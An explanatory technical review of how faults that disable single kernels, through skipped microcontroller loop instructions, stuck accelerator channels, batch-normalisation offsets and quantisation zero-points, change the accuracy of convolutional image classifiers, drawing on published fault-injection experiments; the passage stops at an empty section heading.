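# How the Accuracy of Convolutional Networks Depends on Faults That Disable Single Kernels

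## What does it mean to disable one convolutional kernel?

A convolutional neural network is a program, used mostly on images, that passes a grid of pixel values through a series of layers to produce an answer such as "coat" or "truck". Most of the arithmetic happens in the convolutional layers, each of which applies many small arrays of numbers, called kernels, to the output of the previous layer. Training sets those numbers from labelled examples. The trained network then runs on hardware, such as a microcontroller costing a few dollars or a purpose-built accelerator chip, and a hardware fault can disable a single kernel while the rest of the network keeps working. How much accuracy the network loses depends on which kernel is disabled and on what the next layer receives in place of that kernel's output.

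### How a kernel produces an output channel

A greyscale image is a single grid of brightness values. To apply a 3×3 kernel, the program lays its nine weights over a 3×3 patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it and adds up the nine products. That sum is one value of the output. The program then shifts the kernel by a pixel and repeats until it has covered the image. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, call the resulting grid of sums an output feature map; another common name is output channel. (In signal processing a true convolution flips the kernel first, but as Dumoulin and Visin note, the distinction stops mattering once training chooses the weights.)

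Suppose the kernel has the rows (2, −1, 0), (3, 5, −2) and (0, 1, −3). On a patch where every pixel equals 1, the output is the sum of the weights, 2 − 1 + 0 + 3 + 5 − 2 + 0 + 1 − 3 = 5. Disabling the kernel makes its output 0 on every patch, so what is lost depends on the patch. If the right-hand column of the patch is black (0) and the rest is 1, the working kernel outputs 10. If only the right-hand column is 1, it outputs −5. This kernel gives large values at vertical edges with the bright side on the left, so disabling it removes the most from pictures that contain such edges.

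According to *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), this design is efficient because each output value depends only on a local patch and the same weights serve every patch. Because the weights are shared, disabling a few of them can affect many output values. Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, ran a small network on a microcontroller to sort 28×28 greyscale pictures of clothing into ten categories. Its first layer has 32 kernels of nine weights each. Each kernel, with its bias, accounts for only ten of the network's 70,914 parameters but computes 784 values for every picture.

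Colour images have three channels, and the deeper layers of a network may receive hundreds, one from each kernel of the layer before. A kernel therefore has depth. It holds a separate slice of weights for each incoming channel, and the program adds the results of all the slices into one sum. It also adds a bias, a single learned number per kernel. For kernel k, the value at position (i, j) is

y_k(i, j) = b_k + Σ_c Σ_m Σ_n w_k(c, m, n) · x_c(i + m, j + n)

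where x_c is incoming channel c, w_k holds the kernel's weights, b_k is its bias, and m and n run over the rows and columns of a slice. An activation function follows. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero: a_k = max(0, y_k). Many networks then shrink the channel by pooling, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 block.

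Here, "kernel" always means the whole set of weights behind one output channel. Gaine and colleagues use the word this way and treat "filter" as a synonym. Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, call the whole set a filter and use "kernel" only for a single two-dimensional slice of it. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) and *Towards Adaptive Deep Learning* (2025) make the same distinction. In a layer with 64 incoming channels and 3×3 slices, the whole set has 576 weights and a slice has nine. Losing a slice removes one of the 64 terms in one output channel, whereas losing the whole set removes the channel.

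### What the next layer loses

Each kernel of the next layer has a slice for every channel it receives. Write u_jk for the slice that next-layer kernel j applies to channel k, and ∗ for the sliding operation described above. The next layer's sum is then

s_j = b_j + Σ_k (u_jk ∗ a_k)

If channel k becomes zero, the term u_jk ∗ a_k disappears from s_j for every j. In the clothing network, disabling one kernel in the first layer removes a term from the sums of all 48 kernels in the second.

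The missing term can move a sum in either direction. Suppose the next kernel multiplies channel k by 4 at a single position, and the other terms add up to −12. With a_k = 5 the sum is 8, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. With a_k = 0 the sum is −12, and ReLU outputs 0. Now suppose the weight is −4 and the other terms add up to 12. The healthy sum is −8, which ReLU turns into 0, but without the kernel the sum is 12. Disabling a kernel can therefore remove a later response or create one where the healthy network would output 0. It changes nothing on patches where the kernel's output after ReLU was already 0, such as the one where the example kernel gave −5.

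Residual networks add the input of a block of layers to its output through a shortcut, so if the disabled kernel is at the end of a block, its channel still carries the shortcut's values. This addition also restricts which kernels Li and colleagues can remove individually when they prune such networks.

### Five conditions that all count as "disabled"

Papers describe disabled kernels as skipped, pruned, zeroed out or stuck, and the value that reaches the next layer differs between these cases. With a bias of 2, the example kernel outputs 7 on the same patch of ones when it has no fault.

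| Condition of the kernel | Value passed on at this position |
|---|---|
| Healthy | 7 |
| Products skipped, bias kept | 2 |
| Output zero after activation | 0 |
| Old values left in memory | 12, if the right-hand column was black in the previous picture |
| Channel stuck at a constant | that constant, whatever it is |
| Channel replaced by its mean | 3, if the channel averages 3 over many pictures |

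In all five conditions, the channel no longer carries information about the current picture. The conditions differ in the residue, meaning the values the channel still passes on. If a channel holds the same value v everywhere, and the weights in slice u_jk add up to U, then the channel adds v·U to s_j at every position away from the image border, just as a change in the next kernel's bias would. A residue of zero adds nothing, a small one may have no noticeable effect, and a large one can outweigh the terms from healthy channels.

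The cleanest way to disable a kernel comes from research on pruning, which removes parts of a network so that it needs less computation to run. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) multiplies each output channel by a gate that is either 1 or 0. The gate comes after ReLU, so setting it to 0 removes the kernel's products and bias together. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) sets a unit's weights and bias to 0, which has the same effect as long as no step between the convolution and ReLU adds an offset.

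The effect of a processor fault depends on which step it interrupts. In the simple convolution loop that Gaine and colleagues print, the program first writes the bias into an output position and then adds the products one at a time. A fault that prevents the additions leaves only the bias. If the fault instead skips the kernel's iteration of the loop, the program writes nothing, and the memory keeps the values from an earlier computation. Gaine and colleagues, who combined simulations with tests on a microcontroller, found that when they ended the first layer's loop at its first kernels, the network repeated its answer to the previous picture, which they call a memory effect.

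A faulty accelerator can produce a channel stuck at one value. In *Efficient Error-Tolerant Quantized Neural Network Accelerators*, Gambardella, Kappauf and colleagues (2019) simulate this by fixing a whole output channel in turn at each value its number format allows, including zero.

Replacing a kernel's output with its mean is a method from ablation studies, which remove parts of a trained network, without retraining it, to measure what they contributed. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) call this "zeroing out" a kernel, but they fix its output at its average over a set of validation images. They use the average because it blocks the kernel's information while preserving the mean of the signal, which setting the output to zero would not do. In the sums above, the next layer's total stays right on average and loses only the variation this kernel adds from image to image. A hardware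 fault would produce that average only by chance, so this kind of ablation may understate how much accuracy the network would lose if a fault set the same kernel's channel to zero.

### Why a zero may not stay zero

Many networks insert a further step between the convolution and ReLU. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to speed up training. For each channel, training records the mean μ and the variance σ² of the convolution outputs, and it learns a scale γ and a shift β. In the finished network all four are constants, and a convolution output x becomes

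γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where ε is a small constant that keeps the division stable. Put x = 0, as a fault that wipes out the convolution would, and what remains is

β − γμ / √(σ² + ε)

The batch normalization output, β − γμ/√(σ² + ε), is zero only if the two terms are equal, which would be a coincidence for learned values. Suppose γ = 1.5, β = 1 and √(σ² + ε) = 2. If μ = 4, the output is 1 − 3 = −2, which ReLU clips to zero, so the kernel is silenced. If μ = −4, the output is 1 + 3 = 4, and the next layer receives a channel stuck at 4 for every image. In this example, the effect of the fault depends only on the stored mean μ.

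Pruning avoids this problem. Li and colleagues delete the kernel, its channel, the matching slices in the next layer and the batch-normalisation weights, then retrain the network. A fault leaves the normalisation step running and the next layer's weights unchanged, so the accuracy of pruned and retrained networks is a poor guide to how much accuracy a fault removes.

The normalisation is often no longer a separate step when the network runs on a device. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) folds the normalisation parameters into the weights beforehand, multiplying each weight by γ/√(σ² + ε) and setting the kernel's bias to β − γμ/√(σ² + ε). Skipping a kernel's products but keeping its bias in a folded network therefore gives the same output as setting the convolution to zero and still applying the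 normalisation in an unfolded one.

The main subject of Jacob and colleagues is 8-bit quantisation, which small devices use to save memory and time. In place of 32-bit fractions the device stores weights and channel values as integers with 256 possible codes. A stored code q stands for the real number

r = S · (q − Z)

where S is a scale and Z, the zero-point, is the code that represents a real zero. The device adds up products in a 32-bit integer, rescales the total and clips it to the 8-bit range, so an absurdly large wrong sum simply becomes the largest code. Engineers call such a channel saturated.

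A stored zero does not always represent a real zero. Suppose the values in a channel run from 0 to 6. With codes from 0 to 255, the zero-point (the code for a real zero) is 0, so clearing the memory sets the channel to zero. With codes from −128 to 127, the zero-point is −128, so clearing the memory gives a value of 128 × 6/255, or about 3, the middle of the range. The software that Gaine and colleagues used avoids this by scaling symmetrically around zero. In some of the networks that Gambardella and colleagues work with, channel values have a single bit, and a stored 0 represents −1.

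### Faults, errors and wrong answers

Dependability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. The standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* presents the three as a chain, in which a fault, once activated, causes an error, and an error that propagates causes a failure. In a network, the fault is the physical event, such as a broken wire in an arithmetic unit. The error is the wrong value it produces, such as a channel full of zeros, and the failure is a wrong label. But a faulty circuit that the program never uses causes no error, and ReLU or the healthy channels may absorb an error before it reaches the label.

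Experimenters can inject faults, or they can directly inject the errors that faults cause. Gambardella and colleagues call their method "error injection" rather than "fault injection" because they set a whole channel directly, which amounts to several faults at once when each value has several bits. Their results show how well a network tolerates a stuck channel, but not how often real hardware produces one.

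*FAT* (Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues, 2020) sorts accidental faults by how long they last. Transient faults come mostly from ionising particles, a particular concern in aircraft and spacecraft, and usually corrupt one bit in a data stream or in memory. Permanent faults come from electrical wear, such as metal gradually shifting in a chip's wiring, and can leave a circuit stuck at one value. An error can outlast the fault that caused it. On an FPGA, a chip whose circuits depend on a configuration held in memory, a passing particle can corrupt that configuration, and the circuit then stays wrong until the configuration is rewritten.

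Other faults are deliberate. Gaine and colleagues used electromagnetic pulses and laser light to cause skipped instructions, which affected the network much as accidental ones would. If a stray particle strikes at random, the average drop in accuracy over all kernels is a fair forecast. An attacker may be able to choose the kernel, so the relevant figure is the worst-case accuracy, the lowest found when researchers try each possible single fault of a given kind in turn. Safety engineers tend to want that figure for accidents too, since a permanent fault stays with the device it hits.

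Accuracy here means test accuracy, the share of pictures the network labels correctly in a set that wasn't used to fit the weights. With ten equally common classes, guessing yields 10%. The size of the set limits how precisely a loss of accuracy can be measured. Gambardella and colleagues ran 10,000 test images for every injected error, so one picture changes the accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Gaine and colleagues used sets of 100 for their fault experiments, so one picture changes it by a full point, and a difference of two or three points means little.

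Disabling a kernel can also greatly reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues report the drop for each class separately and point out that, when all classes have equally many pictures, the overall drop is the average of the class drops. If disabling a kernel lowers accuracy by 50 points on one class and does not affect the others, overall accuracy falls by 5 points with ten classes and by 0.05 points with a thousand.

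## What happens when a microcontroller skips a kernel?

A microcontroller computes a layer's kernels one after another in a loop. If a fault disturbs a single instruction in that loop, the program can skip kernels even though every stored weight is still correct. Security engineers call this fault an instruction skip. *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* (2014) describes it as replacing one instruction with a "no operation" and lists clock disturbances, voltage disturbances and laser shots among the ways researchers have produced it. Gaine and colleagues produced instruction skips in the clothing network described above, with electromagnetic pulses and with a laser. Their experiments are the main physical evidence of how skipped kernels affect accuracy.

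### The network and its 100 pictures

The network ran on a Cortex-M4, a 32-bit processor core that ARM designed for small devices. The network has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 48 kernels, followed by two fully connected layers, with 24 and 10 neurons. Each neuron in a fully connected layer receives every value from the previous layer. The last ten neurons output the scores for the ten categories of Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test pictures of clothing.

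Of the network's 70,914 parameters, 56,472 (about 80%) are in the first fully connected layer and 320 are in the first convolutional layer. Each kernel in that convolutional layer has ten parameters, or 0.014% of the total.

The trained network labelled 91% of the full test set correctly. After conversion to 8-bit integers with NNoM, an open-source library for running networks on microcontrollers, it scored between 77% and 88% on random sets of 100 pictures. Gaine and colleagues noticed that the conversion caused integer overflow, meaning that some sums were too large for the memory set aside for them, and report similar results after fixing it. For the fault experiments, they used the set with the lowest accuracy, 77%.

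If a network labels a share p of all pictures correctly, its score on n random pictures has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.77 and n = 100, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points, so another 100 pictures could easily have given 73% or 81%. But sampling error probably does not explain the gap between 77% and 91%. If the true accuracy were 91%, the standard error would be 2.9 points, and 77% would be almost five standard errors lower. Comparing a healthy run with a faulty one on the same 100 pictures is usually more precise than comparing them on two different sets, because both runs use the same difficult pictures.

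### Ending the loop early

In simplified form, the program for the first layer looks like this:

```
k = 1
START:  compute channel k with kernel k
        k = k + 1
        if k is 32 or less, go back to START
apply ReLU, then pooling
```

The line that sends the program back to START is a conditional jump. If a fault skips it, the program continues to ReLU without computing the remaining kernels. A skip after kernel 17 omits kernels 18 to 32, or 15 channels. Gaine and colleagues stress that the effect depends strongly on the implementation, and another library may arrange the loop differently.

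They first simulated exits at different points in the loop, on five sets of 100 pictures. Accuracy fell as the exit came earlier, down to chance when the loop ended at the first kernel, but skipping only the last kernels made little difference. With an exit at the 17th, the network still scored between 75% and 82%. The healthy network scored 77% to 88% on sets of this size, so the loss was probably a few points. The seven-point spread between the sets is no wider than sampling error alone would produce.

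They then repeated the test on the microcontroller with electromagnetic pulses, using the 77% set, and the measured curve nearly matched the simulated one. Some pulses had no effect, which raised the measured accuracy by a few points. For example, if the fault cuts accuracy to 40% and one pulse in ten has no effect, the measured accuracy is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 77 = 43.7%. At the 14th and 19th kernels the board sometimes crashed, which lowered the measured accuracy well below the simulated value. The laser was very hard to synchronise with later passes of the loop, so they used it only at the first kernel, where accuracy was 10%.

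### Why the network repeats its previous answer

An accuracy of 10% can result from the memory effect mentioned earlier as well as from guessing. The program does not clear its working memory between pictures, so after an exit at one of the first kernels, nearly all the channels still hold an earlier picture's values. The later layers then produce the earlier picture's label. With ten equally common categories, that label is correct for the current picture about one time in ten, however accurate the network is without the fault.

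For some uses, this is worse than guessing. In an example from Gaine and colleagues, a device that checks people's identity accepts an unauthorised person because the previous person had permission. The fault does no lasting damage, because the next fault-free run overwrites the old values.

Because of the memory effect, an early exit also differs from silencing the same kernels. Suppose a second-layer kernel multiplies channel 5 by 2 and channel 20 by 3, with a bias of −10. For the current picture, channel 5 holds 1 and channel 20 should hold 0, so the sum is −8 and ReLU outputs 0. Silencing channel 20 doesn't change this result. But if the loop ended at kernel 17 and channel 20 still holds a 6 from the previous picture, the sum is 2 + 18 − 10 = 10, and the next layer receives 10 instead of 0 because of a feature that isn't in the current picture.

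The order of the runs may also matter. If every run in a series ends at kernel 17, nothing recomputes the last 15 channels, and they may hold values from the same old picture throughout the series. If a fault-free run comes before each faulty one, they hold values from a new picture each time. Gaine and colleagues do not report which order they used. We therefore cannot tell from their curve how accuracy would fall if the missing channels were zero, and the curve could be too high or too low.

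Other programs leave different values behind. ARM's own library, CMSIS-NN, rearranges the picture and the kernels into matrices and multiplies them. In a first simulation with this library, Gaine and colleagues skipped one instruction in the first layer's loop over kernels, and the network labelled 98 of 100 pictures "T-shirt". They do not explain why it gave that label. If about ten of the 100 pictures were T-shirts, accuracy would again be close to 10%, although this network gives nearly every picture the same label, while the other network repeats an earlier answer.

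In a physical experiment on another Cortex-M4, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clock Glitch Fault Attacks on Deep Neural Networks and Their Countermeasures*, ended a different loop early. They targeted softmax, the final step that turns the scores into probabilities, which the program computes one class at a time. Skipping the conditional jump after the first class left only that class with a value. The program sets all the positions to zero before the loop, so no old values remained, and the network chose class 0 for most pictures. In a small network for handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 95.88% to 16.09% on 10,000 pictures. In VGGNet, a convolutional network that sorted small colour photographs into ten classes, it fell from 93.30% to 10.00%. Every kernel worked, so the experiment doesn't measure the importance of kernels, but it confirms on hardware that one skipped jump can end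 a loop in a network's program, and that what the memory held beforehand affects the answer.

### Omitting a single kernel

A fault that leaves out only one kernel has to disturb the counter instead of the jump. If the processor executes k = k + 1 twice after kernel 5, the counter goes from 5 to 7, kernel 6 never runs, and the loop continues normally up to 32. This fault repeats an instruction rather than skipping one. Gaine and colleagues state that it is possible with NNoM, but they did not demonstrate it on the chip. They simulated a program in which a fault leaves out one chosen kernel.

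They report that accuracy fell by "up to 20%" depending on the kernel, and liken this to the damage from flipping a few well-chosen bits in stored weights. If the kernel was in the first layer, as the context suggests, a fault affecting 0.014% of the parameters caused a large loss. The 20% could mean percentage points, which would lower accuracy from 77% to 57%, or a share of the original accuracy, which would lower it by 15.4 points to 61.6%.

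Gaine and colleagues do not list the loss for each kernel, so we cannot calculate an average or tell whether one kernel was exceptional or ten were about equally important. They also do not state what the omitted channel contained. In the real program it would probably contain old values, as after an early exit, but a simulation could equally have set it to zero.

Sampling error cannot account for a drop of this size. If a fault spoils 20 of 100 answers and corrects none, the standard error of the loss is 4 points. But the largest of many rough measurements tends to be too high, because choosing the largest favors kernels whose loss the sample overstated. Simulating the same fault on all 10,000 test pictures would reduce the standard error to 0.4 points and show how the loss varies from kernel to kernel. This would require no fault-injection equipment.

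### Are the first kernels the important ones?

Gaine and colleagues offer two reasons why an exit at the 17th kernel reduces accuracy so little. Most networks have more kernels than they need, as research on pruning shows, so losing nearly half of a layer may be tolerable. They also suggest that the first kernels capture most of the useful features, which they say could help an attacker who wants to copy the network.

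Ordinary training should not favour the first kernels. Swapping kernels 3 and 30, together with their biases and the matching slices in the next layer, does not change the function the network computes. Training normally starts from random weights, drawn in the same way for every kernel, and applies the same rule to each. Before training, kernel 30 is therefore as likely as kernel 3 to become important. A network can still end up with its important kernels near the front, but only by chance, and another network trained from a different random start may have a different order.

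This network may well have been such a case. If a kernel whose loss lowers accuracy by 15 or 20 points had been among the last 15, an exit at the 17th should normally have lowered accuracy considerably too. It did not, so the most important kernel was probably among the first 17, unless old values happened to take its place. This would not be a remarkable coincidence, since a single important kernel has a 53% chance of being among the first 17 of 32. The chance that all the important kernels are among the first 17 is 27% if there are two and 7% if there are four.

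Redundancy alone could produce the same curve, because the order of the kernels hardly matters if almost any 17 are enough. One could separate the two explanations by shuffling the kernels, along with their biases and the next layer's matching slices, and simulating the early exits again. Without faults, the shuffled network would work exactly as before. If exits at the 17th kernel still reduced accuracy only slightly in nearly every order, redundancy would explain the result. Large losses in many orders would suggest that the original order happened to be favorable. Gaine and colleagues tested one trained network in one order, which is too little to support a general rule about first kernels.

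### Wrong biases and a disabled ReLU

The same group also attacked the first fully connected layer, where the faults affect single neurons instead of kernels. In one test, the program stored a memory address in place of a neuron's bias. The address is much larger than the learned bias, so the neuron's output no longer depends much on the picture and pushes the final scores in a fixed direction. In another, a skipped instruction stopped ReLU from replacing negative values with zero. The table gives the accuracy on the 77% set.

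| Fault | Simulated | Laser | Electromagnetic pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Wrong bias, neuron 0 | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Wrong bias, neuron 1 | 26% | 26% | 37% |
| Wrong bias, neuron 2 | 40% | 41% | 56% |
| Wrong bias, neuron 3 | 28% | 28% | 35% |
| ReLU lets negative values through | 74% | 74% | 61% |

When the laser corrupted a single bias, accuracy fell by 36 to 51 points, far more than the largest loss reported for an omitted kernel. With the bias of neuron 0 wrong, the network classified about half of the pictures as "T-shirt". The comparison is loose because the faults were in different layers, but it fits the arithmetic of the previous section, in which a large false value can outweigh the correct terms around it. Electromagnetic pulses also changed the biases, but to different values, and the losses were smaller.

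The ReLU fault lowered accuracy by three points both in simulation and with the laser, which is too little to measure reliably on 100 pictures. Skips can also force ReLU to output zero for a positive input, and in simulation this caused even fewer wrong answers. Earlier work on activation functions found the same tolerance. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) describes simulations, based on laser experiments, in which up to 40% of the neurons in a network's last hidden layer had to be faulty before half of its answers were wrong.

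With electromagnetic pulses, however, the ReLU test gave 61%. Some outputs were zero in those runs, which suggests that the pulses forced a few zeros that neither the simulation nor the laser had produced. Gaine and colleagues conclude that simulation predicts most of the behaviour but cannot replace experiments on the device.

### What later physical experiments add

*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) includes a survey table with 17 entries for earlier physical fault attacks on neural networks, on devices from 8-bit microcontrollers to accelerator chips. Six entries record instruction skips. Five of these concern activation functions, including softmax, and only Gaine and colleagues skipped instructions in a convolutional layer. None of the later entries repeats their experiment on the loop over kernels, so its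 result has still been shown only on one small network, with one library and one type of processor.

Several other experiments reached convolutional layers by changing data. Hommes and colleagues describe an electromagnetic attack on the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a commercial accelerator, in which 21% of injections succeeded and caused repeatable wrong answers in convolutional and fully connected layers. Such figures may not hold for other devices. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) warns that fault rates measured on FPGA prototypes do not translate directly to packaged accelerators, because the injection methods differ.

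Some physical evidence also suggests that early layers are more sensitive. *Fault Attacks on ML-based Quantum Control and Error Correction* (2025) used voltage disturbances to disrupt chosen layers of small networks that correct a quantum computer's readings. According to Hommes and colleagues' summary, faults in early layers caused more wrong answers than faults in later ones. These networks do not classify photographs, and the faults did not isolate a kernel, so the result only indirectly supports the idea that first-layer kernels are critical.

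Hommes and colleagues used the same library, CMSIS-NN, and the same type of processor core as Gaine and colleagues. They planted a backdoor in a network beforehand, a hidden response that a fault during operation would trigger. To trigger it, they changed a single value in one output channel to 127, the largest an 8-bit signed integer can hold, and the network then gave the label they had chosen. A normal network kept its original accuracy after such a fault in the first convolutional layer. The location and size of the error both matter, and one extreme value at one position was too small a disturbance to have a noticeable effect. A skipped first-layer kernel in the clothing network, by comparison, leaves all 784 values of a channel uncomputed.

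Their measurements also show that a pulse can corrupt data instead of skipping an instruction. In one test, a processor register held the previous pixel, 54, and the next instruction should have loaded the new pixel, 73. Skipping the load would have left 54 in place, but the pulse left 0. In another test, they simulated skipping one multiply-and-add instruction inside the convolution. The stored value became 127, the same as in the physical attack, rather than a sum missing only a term or two. Skipping an instruction inside a kernel's arithmetic can thus saturate an output value, whereas skipping the whole kernel leaves old values or zeros.

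*Experimental Analysis of the Electromagnetic Instruction Skip Fault Model* questions the assumption that a pulse skips only one instruction, and reports that electromagnetic pulses can make a microcontroller skip several in a row. So although simulation and measurement agreed closely for the kernel loop on the chip tested, a simulation that removes one instruction at a time may miss some of the ways a pulse can disable a kernel in other code or on other chips.

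## What happens when a faulty accelerator unit fixes a whole channel at one value?

A microcontroller computes a layer's channels one after another, whereas an accelerator has an array of processing elements that compute several at once. If a processing element breaks permanently, it corrupts the same channels in every image. How much accuracy the network loses depends on which channels that element computes and what value it outputs for them.

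### How an accelerator shares out the channels

Gambardella and colleagues used FINN, an accelerator design for quantised networks that runs on FPGAs. With P units in a layer, FINN gives channel c to unit

c mod P

which is the remainder after dividing c by P. With 64 channels and 32 units, unit 0 computes channels 0 and 32, unit 1 computes channels 1 and 33, and so on up to unit 31, which computes channels 31 and 63. Engineers call the number of channels per unit the folding factor, here 64/32 = 2. With 64 units, a broken one would damage a single channel. With eight units, it would damage eight.

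A broken unit can also damage several layers. Zahid and colleagues describe two versions of FINN. In the dataflow version, each layer has its own array of units, so a broken unit affects one layer. In the loopback version, a single array computes all the layers in turn. If a loopback array of 32 units follows the remainder rule in convolutional layers with 64, 64, 128, 128 and 256 channels, one broken unit damages 2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 8 = 20 channels.

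### From one defect to a constant channel

A FINN unit multiplies and adds as described earlier, then compares the total with thresholds stored for the channel. The thresholds already include the bias and batch normalisation. A channel that can hold −1, 0 or 1 needs two thresholds. The unit outputs −1 if the total exceeds neither, 0 if it exceeds one and 1 if it exceeds both. With thresholds of −4 and 6, for example, a total of 2 gives 0. But if a defect makes every comparison return "exceeded", the unit outputs 1 at every position of every picture.

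Many defects do less than fix a whole channel at one value. Zahid and colleagues point out that a faulty bit in the weight memory, the multiplier or the adder changes the total, which may still fall between the same two thresholds. They treat a fully stuck channel as the worst case for a broken unit.

Venkatasubramanian, Wan and Cadambe (2026), in *FLARE*, work out the effect of a broken weight register in a systolic array, a grid of units in which each column adds up one output. Column j computes

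y_j = Σ_i w_ij · x_i

If the register in row i of column j holds w_ij + e instead of w_ij, the output of column j is wrong by e · x_i, and the other columns stay correct. Suppose the bit worth 4 is stuck at 1. A weight of 3 then becomes 7, so e = 4, but a weight of 5 does not change because it already has that bit set. When a column computes one output channel, the error in that channel varies with the image and is zero where x_i is 0. The distorted channel still carries some information, unlike a channel fixed at one value.

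Venkatasubramanian and colleagues note that manufacturing defects can escape factory screening and then corrupt results without any error message. Nobody has shown how often such a defect fixes a whole channel. Real accelerators can get stuck on a wrong answer, as *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) reports. In one run, an accelerator on an FPGA under a proton beam labelled 61 pictures correctly and then labelled the next 39 "bird". Neither a frozen output nor an output full of zeros explains this, because each would have produced a class other than "bird". The fault could still have been in the path that carries data into or out of the accelerator, so this run cannot be counted as a stuck channel.

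### Fixing every channel in turn

Gambardella and colleagues ran their networks on a real FPGA. They simulated the faults by overwriting the thresholds of each channel in turn, fixing it at each of its possible values.

The main network, CNV, has six convolutional and three fully connected layers and sorts the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The table gives the accuracy when the most damaging channel is stuck at each value. A channel in these networks holds one of three values with two bits, and either −1 or 1 with one bit.

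| Weights / channel values | Fault-free | Worst at −1 | Worst at 0 | Worst at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit / 1 bit | 79.22% | 75.30% | no such value | 73.01% |
| 1 bit / 2 bits | 82.66% | 73.81% | 79.91% | 71.85% |
| 2 bits / 2 bits | 84.29% | 74.80% | 82.44% | 74.18% |

In the network with two-bit weights, fixing a channel at zero lowered accuracy by at most 1.85 percentage points. Fixing one at −1 lowered it by up to 9.49 points, and fixing one at +1 by up to 10.11, more than five times as much. In the network with one-bit weights and two-bit channel values, the corresponding losses were 2.75 points at zero, 8.85 at −1 and 10.81 at +1. Testing only silenced kernels would therefore have made both networks seem fairly robust, and would have missed most of the accuracy loss that a broken unit can cause.

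### Why zero was the mildest value

Gambardella and colleagues suggest that two-bit channels lose more accuracy than one-bit channels because fixing a channel at −1 amounts to two simultaneous bit faults. This cannot explain why the loss depends on the fixed value, since the injection sets both bits for every value, and the largest losses occurred at +1.

A likelier explanation is the distance between the stuck value and the values the channel normally holds. If a healthy channel has mean μ and variance Var(a), fixing it at v causes a mean squared error of

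Var(a) + (v − μ)²

If a channel holds −1, 0 and 1 equally often, its mean is 0 and its variance is 2/3. Fixing the channel at 0 gives a mean squared error of 2/3, while fixing it at −1 or 1 gives 2/3 + 1 = 5/3, which is 2.5 times as much.

The extra error also has the same sign everywhere, so it shifts the next layer's totals the way a changed bias would. Fixing the channel at 0 doesn't cause this shift in this example.

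This depends on zero being near the channel's mean, which is plausible here because the values are symmetric around zero. It is less plausible after ReLU, where zero is the lowest possible value. If a channel usually holds large values after ReLU, fixing it at zero could do more harm than fixing it at an intermediate value. Gambardella and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that the stuck value matters, but weaker evidence that zero is always the least harmful.

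### Most of the damage came from the middle layers

To decide which channels to give backup copies, Gambardella and colleagues counted the channels that lowered accuracy by at least 0.5, 1 or 2 points when stuck at their most harmful value. These counts show how many kernels are critical, which the result for the worst channel alone does not. The table below gives the counts for the convolutional layers of the 1-bit network.

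| Layer | Channels | At least 0.5 points | At least 1 point | At least 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 17 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 | 64 | 63 | 51 | 24 |
| 2 | 128 | 106 | 80 | 35 |
| 3 | 128 | 113 | 75 | 9 |
| 4 | 256 | 87 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 640 | 386 | 221 | 70 |

Fixing a single channel at one value lowers accuracy by at least one percentage point for about a third of the channels (221 of 640), and by at least two points for 11%. With 10,000 pictures, a one-point loss means a net 100 additional wrong answers, too many to attribute to chance. In the network with two-bit weights, the loss is at least one point for half of the channels and at least two for 30%, although that network is more accurate without faults.

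Layer 0, the first layer, was much less sensitive than the next three. Only 11% of its channels lowered accuracy by a point or more when fixed at one value, compared with 80% in layer 1. Gaine and colleagues' results on a microcontroller suggested that first-layer kernels can be critical. A few were critical here too, but most of the critical kernels are in later layers. Layer 4 has the most channels, but only eight of them lowered accuracy by that much.

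No stuck channel in the fully connected layers lowered accuracy by even half a point. Gambardella and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in such layers. A stuck neuron also supplies only one wrong value, rather than the whole map of wrong values that a stuck convolutional channel supplies. In a separate network with only fully connected layers, trained on handwritten digits, the worst stuck neuron lowered accuracy by 0.09 points.

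The text mentions six convolutional layers, but the table labels only five that way, so the first layer marked "fully connected", with 256 channels, may be the sixth. Fixing any one of its channels lowers accuracy by less than half a point. If the layer is convolutional, the share of convolutional channels where this fault lowers accuracy by at least a point falls from 35% to 25%.

### Channels whose loss raised accuracy

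In every network, fixing certain channels improved the score. The largest gain in the 1-bit network was 0.54 points, from 79.22% to 79.76%. Gambardella and colleagues write that this gain came from fixing channel 2 of layer 0 at +1, but their table lists the figure under −1. They conclude that the network still contained redundant channels, perhaps because of overfitting, and that one could prune them without retraining.

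Some of these gains may be luck. Suppose fixing a harmless channel changes 400 of the 10,000 answers, and each change is equally likely to be from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The net change then has a standard error of √400 = 20 pictures, or 0.2 percentage points. The 1-bit network has 1,920 channels in the listed layers, and each can be fixed at two values, which makes 3,840 tests. Among that many harmless changes, the largest gain could easily reach half a point by chance. Testing the network on new pictures with the chosen channel fixed would show whether the gain is real. Whether or not it is, many channels are nearly useless to the network, because fixing them barely changes the score.

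### When two channels share a unit

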